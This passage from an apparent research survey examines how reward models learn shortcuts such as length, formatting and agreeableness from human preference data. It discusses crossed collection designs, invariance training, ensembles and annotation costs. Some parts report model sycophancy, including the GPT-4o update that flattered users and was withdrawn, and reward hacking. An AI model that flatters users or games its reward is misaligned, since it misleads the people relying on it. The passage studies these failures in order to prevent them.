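Some shortcuts do not appear in any list of features. Blank and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 comparisons made models more sycophantic because of which models wrote the responses, although the comparisons did not favor agreement in the text itself.

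### One reward model for each condition

A lab that has collected data under several conditions can train a separate reward model on the data from each, then score the same test pairs with every model. Kern and colleagues did this with their five screen layouts. For preference data, the test set should include pairs in which checked quality favours one response and the suspected feature favours the other, because models with different shortcuts can still agree on easy pairs.

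Some disagreement between reward models is due to chance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same data. Their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, or a typical spread of about two points. Part of this spread is harmless because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores. A lab should therefore compare score differences within pairs rather than raw scores. It should also train several models per condition and check whether models from different conditions disagree more than models from the same condition.

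A simpler test fits the regression from the sixteen-cell design separately in each condition and compares the weights. Suppose it gives these results:

| Condition | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Length relative to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Crowd workers in a hurry | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Specialists | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Specialists with a warning about length | 1.0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

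The weights on length and quality are both half as large among the hurried crowd workers. Noise alone would produce this, because an annotator's reliability, which the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls "rationality", multiplies every weight. The ratio in the last column removes this effect and shows that specialists give length less weight relative to quality. A change of sign is easier to interpret, because carelessness cannot turn a positive weight into a negative one.

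Movva and colleagues found that several response features raise the predicted win rate in some datasets and lower it in others. Flippant jokes, for example, raise it on Reddit and Arena but lower it on HH-RLHF. These datasets have different annotators, prompts and instructions, so it is unclear which difference explains the reversals.

The same problem arises when the lab trains a model on all conditions but one and measures its accuracy on the held-out condition. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that even datasets with the same stated aim differ in prompts, response sources, labelling rules and how often the longer response wins. Any of these differences could cause accuracy to fall from one dataset to another. With crossed factors, the lab can hold out one level of one factor, such as all the prompts from users, and keep everything else the same. It also needs a model trained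 on the held-out condition for comparison, because some conditions are harder to predict.

### Training on what stays the same

If a feature's relation to the labels changes between conditions, a model can learn to ignore it. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this idea into a training method. They look for a representation of the data on which the same final classifier is the best one in every condition. In practice, researchers add a penalty to the loss:

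sum over conditions e of [ R(e) + λ × (slope of R(e) when all scores are multiplied by w, at w = 1)² ]

R(e) is the average loss in condition e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A nonzero slope means larger or smaller scores would fit that condition better.

Suppose the longer response wins 90% of comparisons in one condition and 70% in another, and the model scores responses only by length. The best weight on length is 2.2 in the first condition and 0.85 in the second. Ordinary training on the combined data gives a weight of 1.39. The slopes there are −0.14 and +0.14, so the penalty applies. Only a weight of zero avoids the penalty completely, but it raises the summed loss by 0.39, so the total of loss and penalty is lower at zero than at 1.39 only if λ is above about 10. A quality feature that predicts the labels equally well in both conditions would incur no penalty.

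In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested the method on text classification. They created two conditions in which a shortcut was strong, but stronger in one than in the other, then reversed it in the test data. The method beat ordinary training in all nine experiments, by 7 to 58 percentage points. For one shortcut in book reviews, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 67.2%. On data where the shortcut still worked, accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points because the method gave up useful information.

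The benefit tended to grow as the two conditions differed more, and it disappears when they are identical. Grunenwald and colleagues also cite earlier work in which naturally occurring genres worked poorly as conditions, and conditions built to differ in a known bias worked better. This favours planned collection over splitting an existing dataset by whatever labels it has. However, the tests used classification tasks, and only the last layer of a small language model was trained.

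Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) apply a related idea of invariance to reward models in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* and report better accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. They acknowledge that their implementation benefits from knowing the shortcuts beforehand, so it doesn't replace a search for them.

### How many conditions are enough?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how many conditions are needed to tell spurious features from stable ones in a linear model with unlimited data. There must be more conditions than spurious features, which are features whose relation to the label varies across conditions. With too few conditions, a combination of spurious features can look stable even though each one varies.

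For example, suppose the winners exceed the losers by an average of 2 units of length and 1 unit of formatting in one condition, and by 1 unit of length and 2 of formatting in another. The differences add up to 3 in both conditions, so if the spread is also the same, a model can use the sum of length and formatting without penalty. A third condition in which both differences are 2 would expose this shortcut, because they would add up to 4. Grunenwald and colleagues needed only two conditions because they varied one shortcut at a time.

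The sixteen-cell design has eight collection conditions. If the annotator pool, the instructions and the prompt source each shift the features by a fixed amount, regardless of the other two factors, these eight conditions reveal no more than four well-chosen ones would. The theorem then covers at most three spurious features. Text has many more, so a lab can't expect this kind of training to remove all of them.

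The results for nonlinear models are worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that behaves perfectly on almost all the training data but reverts to the spurious features when a new condition is different enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) adds a simple case in which the method picks an invariant model that generalises worse than another invariant one.

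Even with enough conditions, the method keeps shared biases and may discard quality that only some annotators recognise, as in the earlier drug-dosage example. Conditions are therefore more useful for testing suspected shortcuts than for automatically producing a reward free of them.

### Why an ensemble can share one shortcut

Some labs train several reward models on the same data and average their scores, hoping that the errors cancel. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that these ensembles do better than single models but still reward some bad responses, because all the members make similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when only the fine-tuning differed.

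Like the bias of an annotator pool, the error of member i has a shared part s and a part of its own, d(i). Averaging k members leaves an error variance of

Var(s) + Var(d)/k

Suppose the error shared by all members of an ensemble (s) and the error specific to each member (d) both have a standard deviation of one point. A single model then has a typical error of 1.41 points. Averaging ten models reduces it to 1.05, and adding more cannot reduce it below 1. Disagreement between members depends only on d, so it stays the same even if s is five times as large. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about disagreement, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging helps if the members are unbiased.

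When an ensemble is trained on the set of 100 pairs where the longer response is better in 90, every member learns from the same 90 pairs. The members may all favour length to a similar degree, and their agreement could falsely reassure the lab. Members can also share errors that come from a common base model. *SteerRM* (2026) found internal features related to Markdown in one reward model and suppressed the same features in five others from the Llama 3.1 family. Accuracy on difficult pairs improved in all five, by as much as 28 points. The paper attributes the Markdown bias to the shared base model, although similar preference data might also explain it.

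*Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of language models as graders, warns that discarding cases where the models disagree could remove those where one model correctly spots a safety problem that the others miss. An ensemble is more informative if its members are trained on data collected under different conditions. If longer responses tend to be better in one condition but not in another, the members should disagree about long, poor responses.

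### Annotators' written reasons

A choice between a long, correct answer and a short, wrong one doesn't reveal which difference mattered, but the annotator could say. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use such reasons in training. Their method, ReCouPLe, converts a written reason into a direction ψ in the space of numbers that represents a robot's behaviour. It then splits the representation φ of each recorded movement into a part along that direction and a remainder:

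φ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ + remainder

Training makes the first part explain the preference. One version also pushes the two movements in a pair toward equal scores on the remainder, so the remainder can't explain the preference.

One test of ReCouPLe, which trains reward models on comparisons accompanied by reasons, used simulated robot arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour, and the test pairs swapped the colours. For picking up the cube, a reward model trained on that task without reasons chose correctly in 54% of test pairs. ReCouPLe, trained on two tasks, reached 82%, compared with 60% for an ordinary model trained on the same two. It still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, so a lab might not need to ask for a reason every time.

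The reasons in these experiments were synthetic and true, whereas human annotators may not know why they chose a response. Someone swayed by length is also more likely to write "more thorough" than "longer". Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 written explanations from Community Alignment with the features active in each pair. They found that 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. This suggests that the explanations are informative but leave much out.

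Annotators' written reasons may be more useful as evidence of shortcuts than as training targets. If a feature strongly predicts choices but annotators almost never mention it, it is a good candidate for a randomised test. The omission does not prove that the feature is a shortcut, because annotators may also fail to mention features they have good reason to value.

### Recovering hidden factors

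*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) aims to separate quality from spurious features inside the model's representation, and proves when this is possible. In the easier case, the lab has a measurable stand-in for the spurious feature, such as the presence of an agreeable phrase. The method learns hidden factors that are independent of the stand-in and trains the reward model on those alone. In a test with an artificial sycophantic phrase, accuracy under the worst distribution shift was 63%, compared with 47% for ordinary training.

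The theory defines the factors worth keeping as those independent of the stand-in. If length is the stand-in and better responses also tend to be longer, quality is not independent of length, and the method may discard some information about quality. The method is safest when the data were collected so that quality and length are unrelated.

When the lab has no stand-in, the proof relies on differences between annotators. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the factors, that every annotator uses all the quality factors, and that no spurious factor influences everyone. Under these assumptions, the factors that all annotators share are the quality factors. The last assumption fails if every annotator prefers longer responses, and the second fails if crowd workers can't check a dosage. Ng and colleagues did not test this case experimentally, and they note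 that a spurious factor shared by everyone would be indistinguishable from a quality factor.

### False alarms

Searching for unknown features means running many tests. With 32 features in each of seven datasets, that makes 224 tests, and about 11 would pass the usual 5% significance level even if no feature had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to about 0.0002. Movva and colleagues use this correction when they check descriptions and when they compare demographic groups.

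Combining 100 groups of prompts with 100 groups of features makes 10,000 combinations, about 500 of which would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. In a companion analysis that combines features with the content of the responses instead of with prompts, Bhalla and colleagues keep a combination only if its effect has the same sign in both halves of the data. A combination with no real effect still passes that check half the time. A stricter method would be to search one half and then test only the 20 strongest candidates on the other, at a threshold of 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20).

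Very large datasets make even trivial effects statistically significant. With 100,000 independent comparisons, a win rate of 50.5% is more than three standard errors from 50%. A lab should decide in advance how large an effect has to be before it acts.

Some effects are large and real but aren't shortcuts. Annotators in Community Alignment strongly disfavoured responses about sustainability, although 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Marking those responses down was reasonable, but it would be wrong for a question about low-carbon travel. If the lab treated prompts where sustainability is relevant and prompts where it isn't as separate conditions, the weight on sustainability might change sign between them, and invariance training would push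 it toward zero for both.

Differences between people can also be legitimate. In the same dataset, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A single correction for "list bias" would suit some users and annoy others.

To tell an interaction from a shortcut, a lab can keep the pairs fixed and vary only the annotators or the instructions, so that differences in prompts can't explain a change in a feature's weight. If the weight changes only between kinds of prompt, the lab can add checked quality to the regression for each kind. A brief answer may win on requests for brevity because it is better, and its advantage should then shrink or disappear once the regression includes quality. If the advantage remains, the annotators may be biased, or the quality check may have missed something users care about.

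## What do labs and public datasets do now, and what would planned variation cost?

To vary the judges while keeping the pairs fixed, a lab needs different kinds of people to judge the same pairs, and a record of who judged what. Few existing collections have both. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama 2 (2023) set the pattern for much of the later work. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published 40,476 comparisons that the chip maker NVIDIA commissioned from paid annotators. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources, then had people and language models check part of them.

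| Collection | Judges | Instructions | Prompts | Responses | Recorded for each comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | One set, revised along the way | Contractors' and users' | Several from OpenAI's models | Unpublished |
| HH-RLHF | 115 annotators | Two tasks: helpfulness, harmlessness | Annotators' own | Anthropic's models | Task, but not annotator |
| Llama 2 | Hired annotators | Two tasks: helpfulness, safety | Annotators' own | Two variants of the model | Unpublished |
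| PRISM | 1,500 people | Three types of conversation | Annotators' own | Random draw from 21 models | Annotator, type of conversation, model |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | One set | A shared list, then annotators' own | Three deliberately different, one default | Annotator, with reasons for 44% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Different pools for different subjects | Extra rules for some subjects | Different sources for different subjects | Two of 17 models | Subject, language, individual scores with reasons |
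| Tülu 3 | An AI judge | One set | Many sources | A pool of models | Prompt source |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Fewer than 20 people, plus AI judges | A separate guideline for each pair | Over 40 datasets | Whatever those datasets contained | Type of task, objectivity, controversy |

None of the eight crosses all four factors. PRISM and Community Alignment come closest. PRISM asked each participant for all three types of conversation and drew the models for the first responses at random, so neither the conversation type nor the initial models depend on who is judging. But after the first choice, responses come from whichever model the person preferred, and only one person judged each prompt.

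In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so annotators and pairs are crossed in more than 25,000 judgements. Country and language still vary together, as they did in the survey by Zhang and colleagues that preceded the dataset. Participants in that survey saw the same prompts in professional translation, and people in the United States chose the default Llama answer 61% of the time, compared with 35% for people in India. Tastes may differ that much between the countries, or the default answer may read worse in Hindi. Having bilingual participants judge both versions could have separated the two explanations.

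### Three combinations out of four

HelpSteer3-Preference has specialist annotators, detailed guidelines and varied prompts, but these all change together from one subject to the next. The last column gives the standard deviation of the scores, which run from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better).

| Subset | Annotators | Company | Prompt source | Extra instruction | Spread of scores |
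|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No special requirement | Scale AI | WildChat | None | 2.04 |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | Scale AI | WildChat | None | 2.06 |
| Code | Software engineering experience | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Check comments and coding style | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | Fluent in the language | Translated | ShareGPT | Penalise answers in the wrong language | 1.70 |

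Annotators for the first three subsets mostly gave clear preferences, while the multilingual scores cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations but cannot tell which is right. Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less.

The code subset helps a little, because it was annotated by the same company as the first two subsets and takes its prompts from the same source as the last. Changing the prompt source while keeping the company lowers the spread by about 0.13, and changing the company while keeping the source lowers it by another 0.22. This is weak evidence that the company is responsible, because the subject and the language change too. No subset has Translated's annotators working on WildChat prompts. Sending a few hundred multilingual pairs to both companies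 would have tested the first explanation directly.

In the code subset, the average score is −0.128, a slight lean toward the first response. If the 8,857 comparisons are independent, that average is about six standard errors from zero. Wang and colleagues suggest either that some models appeared more often in one position or that annotators favour the first response. Randomizing the order of each pair would have ruled out the first explanation.

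Their cleaning procedure also removes some of the evidence needed to find shortcuts. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. The reported agreement of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect, therefore covers only the judgements they kept. If two specialists object to a long, wrong answer and three other annotators like it, this procedure discards the specialists' judgements. A lab that filters this way for training should keep the discarded judgements for analysis.

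The released data include pairs whose average preference rounds to zero, which can happen when some annotators slightly prefer one response and others slightly prefer the other. The researchers did not train on these pairs, but the pairs are candidates for the score-gap test on ties. Checking for a bias that comes from the response source would be harder, because NVIDIA lists the subject, language, context, responses and scores among the contents of each comparison, but not which of the 17 models wrote which response.

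### What the leading labs disclose

Much less is known about the data behind commercial models. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference collection as one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is also unknown. Some labs may already run crossed experiments on their annotators without publishing them.

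Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists for annotation, directly or through vendors, even though these labs had the strongest models. Public datasets rely much more on language models. Of the 40 million pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected, more than 99% have prompts or responses written by language models, and people fully verified fewer than 500,000.

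Their experiments show why they kept people involved at all. Filtering a set of pairs with language models alone improved their reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering with human annotation improved it by 2.3. They also measured how well several ways of labelling reproduced their verified labels:

| Who labels | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
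|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, shown similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

The annotators who produced the verified labels could use search engines and language models, so the comparison favours methods that resemble that process. If the annotators share a bias, the comparison would also count agreement with that bias as accuracy.

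For mathematics and code, developers increasingly skip comparisons and reward correct answers or programs that pass their tests. Rubrics extend this idea to less clear-cut requests by breaking a good answer into separate requirements. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues' comparison on the benchmark RewardBench 2, the best rubric-based model scored 82.1, close to the 84.1 scored by their own best model trained only on the curated pairs.

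These methods reduce the number of human comparisons a lab needs, but the comparisons that remain may be the harder ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot no program can verify. If reward models rely on style mostly where they cannot judge quality, these remaining comparisons are the most likely to lead them to learn shortcuts.

### A signal nobody designed

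In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

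As an experiment, this kind of feedback has almost every weakness discussed so far. People judge answers to their own prompts and decide whether to press the button at all. There is usually no second response to compare and no independent check on whether the answer was right. All four factors vary greatly, but none varies independently of the others.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations and a trial with a small share of users, and both looked good. But users who like agreeable answers will also like them in a trial, so the trial was a second measurement with the same bias. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the good evaluation and trial results.

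A few hundred rewritten pairs, differing only in whether the answer agrees with the user, could have shown whether the new signal favoured agreement. The pairs would have needed judgements from the kind of user who presses the feedback buttons, as well as a checked answer. OpenAI might not have acted on the result, given that it went ahead despite a warning from its testers.

### Is consistent data better than varied data?

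In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) use "consistent" to mean that the score gaps between paired responses are similar in size. They measure these gaps with a first reward model trained on HH-RLHF, then keep the pairs with the largest gaps. This kind of consistency is unrelated to whether the annotators, prompts or styles vary, so the paper does not support the objection to planned variation that reward models seem to learn better from consistent data.

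The filter improved the language model in their tests. GPT-4 judged Llama 2's responses better than the dataset's preferred responses in 89.8% of cases when Llama 2 was trained using a reward model built on the best 60% of pairs, compared with 80.1% when the reward model was built on all the pairs. Much of the gain probably comes from removing errors and near-ties. GPT-4 agreed with the original label less than half the time among the fifth of sampled pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time among the fifth with the largest. But the filtered reward models were not noticeably more accurate on held-out comparisons, and filtering out too many pairs made the language models worse. Lin and colleagues suspect that training on the remaining data produced an oversimplified preference.

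This filter tends to discard the evidence against shortcuts, which is a serious flaw. In the two-feature example, the better response is also longer in 80% of pairs, and the trained weights are 0.41 on quality and 0.16 on length. The model separates the two responses by about 1.1 points when quality and length agree and by 0.5 points when they conflict. Keeping the 60% of pairs with the largest gaps would therefore delete every conflicting pair, and those pairs are the only evidence against the shortcut. The effect would be less clear-cut in real data, where gaps vary for many other reasons, but the filter would still tend to remove conflicting pairs. Lin and colleagues tested their reward models for sycophancy and other undesirable tendencies and found slightly less of them overall than with random selection, although the results varied considerably. A lab that uses the filter can count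 the conflicting pairs before and after applying it.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues raise a more relevant worry. In early experiments, they found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach reward models spurious correlations, such as a reliance on text format. They give no numbers and call the finding under-studied. Such correlations could arise if one pool chose a direct recommendation over a list of options 80% of the time and an equally large pool did so 20% of the time, while both chose the response with headings 58% of the time. In the combined data, the recommendation would win half its comparisons, so a reward model could learn only the preference for headings.

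The remedy is to give the model an input that indicates which preference applies. With the pool as that input, a model can learn that one group wants recommendations and the other wants options, and it predicts 80% of choices instead of 58%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues similarly report that they could avoid the conflicts by writing out the preference behind each pair in advance. This is a reason to record the collection condition for every comparison and not to train on varied data without that record.

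Liu, Zeng and colleagues ran a rough test of unplanned variety by training a reward model on nearly all the popular public preference datasets combined. It averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, half a point less than a model trained on the best single dataset. The datasets differ in quality as well as in their prompts, judges and rules, so the result is weak evidence about planned variety.

### Which variations helped

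*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic study that varies the scoring of responses, the choice of prompts and the construction of pairs one at a time. The researchers started from a version of Tülu 3 without preference training, generated responses with 17 open models, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score them from 0 to 9, and trained with DPO. Every judge was a language model, so the results may not carry over to human judges.

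The most useful experiment here concerned which model wrote each response. In all three versions of the data, half the responses came from the model being trained and half from other models.

| How sources and labels were combined | Average score |
|---|---|
| Each source can win or lose | 29.4 |
| The model's own response always wins | 23.4 |
| The other models' response always wins | 15.9 |

The researchers suspect that the model exploits superficial patterns when one source always wins. That fits what Blank and colleagues found with sycophancy, using a completely different measure. In the last row, another likely cause is that DPO keeps training the model away from its own way of writing. Balancing the sources requires no extra responses, because all three versions use the same mixture. Variety helped here, as long as it was not confounded with the label. Pairing the model's own responses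 with other models' also did better than using either source alone, by 2.6 and 1.4 points.

Their results on large gaps conflict with those of Lin and colleagues. Pairs whose scores differed by two or three points gave the best results. Pairs one point apart did 1.3 points worse on average, and pairs four or more points apart did 5.4 points worse. The labels may explain part of the disagreement. HH-RLHF has a single human judgement per pair and many errors, which a large gap helps screen out. With AI scores, a large gap may just mean that the losing response is terrible and that a model learns little from it.

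Instructions produce a conflict too. Asking the AI judge to score one response at a time, with a minimal prompt, gave an average of 43.5, while comparing pairs under detailed guidelines written for each task gave 40.3. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found the opposite with people. The same annotators worked under three arrangements, on three different subsets of the data:

| What annotators received | Improvement in the reward model |
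|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
| The same, plus a guideline and other notes on the pair | 1.1 points |
| The same, plus search, language models and a full protocol | 3.2 points |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the step from 0.4 to 1.1 could be due to differences between the subsets. The last step is too large for that, but practice may have contributed to it if the annotators reached the full protocol last. These are the only results here from varying the instructions for human annotators in a working data pipeline. They measure general performance, and nobody checked whether the protocol changed how often annotators chose the longer response.

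He and colleagues combined their best choices, and the average rose from 40.4 to 45.7 with 14,000 pairs. They added the changes one at a time in a fixed order, so we can't tell from the experiment whether one change alters the effect of another. Testing every combination of their three components at two levels each (a factorial design) would have taken eight training runs.

### How far careful labelling gets without a design

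The best evidence that a lab can manage without planned variation comes from Skywork-Reward-V2 (Liu, Zeng and colleagues), the source of all the results below. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, pairs responses that differ slightly in content and varies their style separately.

| Reward model | Style favours the better response | Similar style | Style favours the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
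| First Skywork version, Llama (8 billion parameters) | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| INF-ORM, Llama (70 billion) | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen (0.6 billion) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen (8 billion) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama (8 billion) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

No one crossed any factors to build the training data, yet the last model is right 86.5% of the time when style favors the wrong response. The 70-billion-parameter model, previously the best open reward model, is right 54% of the time.

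The three Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on the same 26 million pairs. Of the two Qwen models, the larger loses 22 points between the first column and the last, and the smaller loses 36. We would expect this if a model relies on style when it cannot assess the content. The same data can be good enough for a larger model even if they leave a smaller one dependent on style.

This result may not extend to sycophantic or confidently vague answers, because RM-Bench covers only styles that its designers thought of. The method also needed tens of millions of existing pairs, which a lab collecting judgements on its own model's responses will not have. The result is still strong, and it suggests that a lab with a fixed budget should compare planned variation with spending the same money on better labels.

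### What a comparison costs

Published prices are scarce. Liu, Zeng and colleagues estimate that their human annotations cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes, often after a language model had already checked the facts. Some of the annotators were unpaid researchers on the project. For planning, Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a label from language models that have seen human examples, and $0.01 for a pair that mostly passes through automatic filters.

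Specialists cost much more. Zhang and colleagues paid Community Alignment's annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. Assuming each comparison takes three minutes, that is $1.40 to $4.50 per comparison, compared with $0.75 at the $15 an hour that Juzek and Ward paid. At Community Alignment's rates, an ordinary collection of the same size would cost between $330,000 and $1.05 million in pay alone.

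Fixed costs are harder to see from outside. Besides hiring a vendor and agreeing on instructions, a lab needs its training pipeline ready before the first batch arrives, according to Lambert. A smaller contract costs around $500,000. A typical contract might run for six weeks. The first weeks go to calibration, and labs expect to throw out a larger share of those early batches than of later ones.

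### Pricing one diagnostic batch

The sixteen-cell design needed about 4,300 comparisons, or 4,400 with 22 people in each of the four groups. Suppose all four groups judge the same 1,100 pairs, which come from 550 prompts. For each prompt, a language model writes the four answers described earlier (short or long, correct or wrong). These form two pairs, one in which the longer answer is better and one in which it is worse.

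The estimate below assumes $15 an hour for crowd workers, $90 for specialists and $100 for the lab's own staff. It also assumes that half the candidates fail the screening.

| Item | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write and pilot two sets of instructions | 120 staff hours | $12,000 |
| Screen 176 candidates | 1 hour each | $9,240 |
| Train 88 annotators | 1 hour each | $4,620 |
| Analyse the results | 80 staff hours | $8,000 |
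| **Fixed costs** | | **$33,860** |
| Check 2,200 responses (specialists) | 5 minutes each | $16,500 |
| Collect 4,400 comparisons | 3 minutes each | $11,550 |
| **Costs that grow with the batch** | | **$28,050** |
| **Total** | | **$61,910** |

Collecting the comparisons accounts for less than a fifth of the total cost. Establishing which answers are correct costs more, and setup costs more than either. If a vendor charges twice what it pays its annotators and checkers, the total rises to about $104,000.

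Beside a $500,000 contract, that is an extra 12% to 21%. Beside the $50,000 budget that Liu, Zeng and colleagues use as their example, it is out of the question. (Their example is itself optimistic. It spends $25,000 on human labels and $25,000 on labels from language models, then adds several million automatically filtered pairs, which at $0.01 each would cost tens of thousands more.)

Using only prompts with automatically checkable answers would remove most of the $16,500, but the batch would then provide no direct evidence about open-ended advice. Giving every group its own pairs would make the results hold for a wider range of responses, but it would require checking 8,800 responses and add $49,500. A second batch with the same annotators and instructions would cost about $28,000, plus the cost of some analysis.

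The cheapest useful version drops the specialists and tests only the warning against rewarding length, using annotators who already work for the lab. With checkable prompts, 4,400 comparisons by crowd workers cost $3,300, and most of the remaining expense is staff time. At $0.05 a label, an AI judge could compare all 1,100 pairs in both orders and under both sets of instructions for $220. A single AI judge is one annotator, however many labels it produces, so the result would apply only to that judge.

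The required number of people also depends on who labels the main data. The figure of 4,300 applies if the lab wants to use a sample of annotators to learn about a whole pool. Fewer than 20 people produced the human labels for Skywork-Reward-V2. If the same 20 people will label everything, the lab only needs to know how those 20 behave, and about 2,200 comparisons would be enough to detect a three-point pull toward length. That is roughly a week of work at the Skywork team's reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week.

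A lab with a vendor contract might fit the batch into the calibration weeks, when it has to teach annotators the instructions anyway and expects to discard some of their work. Vendors often discount the first batches too. But annotators are still learning then, so the lab should repeat a smaller version near the end to see whether the bias has changed. It also has to decide early, because vendors schedule math and code specialists weeks ahead.

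### Varying everything, or only a test batch

A lab worried about conflicting preferences could use one pool and one set of instructions for its main data, and vary them only in the diagnostic batch. This answers most of the objection from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, because the reward model never trains on the conflicting judgements. It also keeps the expensive part of the design small.

But a test batch cannot correct an imbalance between quality and style in the main data, so the lab has to balance prompts and responses throughout the collection. This does not require anyone to disagree about what is good. In He and colleagues' experiment, having each source win some comparisons and lose others raised performance substantially. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar got more than half the benefit of full randomisation by mismatching a tenth of their data. There is better evidence for varying pairs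 throughout the collection than for varying judges throughout it.

Some labs will need varied judges throughout their data, because a model that serves both patients and doctors has to learn from both. The reward model should then take each judge's group as an input, so that it does not average the two groups' preferences.

The batch should look like ordinary work to the annotators. If they notice that half the long answers contain errors, they may start distrusting length, and the measured bias will shrink without any change in how they label the rest of the data. Mixing the diagnostic pairs with ordinary ones helps hide the pattern. With 4,400 diagnostic pairs in a collection of 100,000, an annotator would see one in about every 23 comparisons. The warning is harder to hide, because annotators who receive it must either work under it throughout or stop labelling the main data.

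None of the eight collections included both a crossed diagnostic batch and a uniform main batch, but several did part of this. For InstructGPT, OpenAI divided its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training, so they generalized fairly well to new annotators. But all five groups were recruited through the same process, and a taste they all shared would have raised both figures.

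Liu, Zeng and colleagues used a small trusted set to guide the labelling of a large cheap one, much as one would use a diagnostic batch. In each of eight rounds, they tested the current reward model on human-verified pairs, then searched their pool for similar pairs to label next. They retrieved up to eight for each pair the model got wrong and one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. But the human-verified pairs all came from one team using one protocol. If that team had favoured long answers, the search would have treated the model's correct preference for a short answer as an error and looked for more pairs like it.

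HelpSteer3-Preference might have needed only small changes to include planned variation. NVIDIA already paid for at least three judgements of every pair. For a random few thousand pairs, it could have taken one of the three from a different company's annotators, which would have allowed a comparison of annotator pools on the same pairs and cost little more than the extra annotator training. It could also have varied the instructions by giving half the annotators one additional sentence about length. Nobody has yet published such a batch together with the behaviour of the model later trained on the main data, so it is unknown how well a bias measured in the batch would predict a shortcut in the model.
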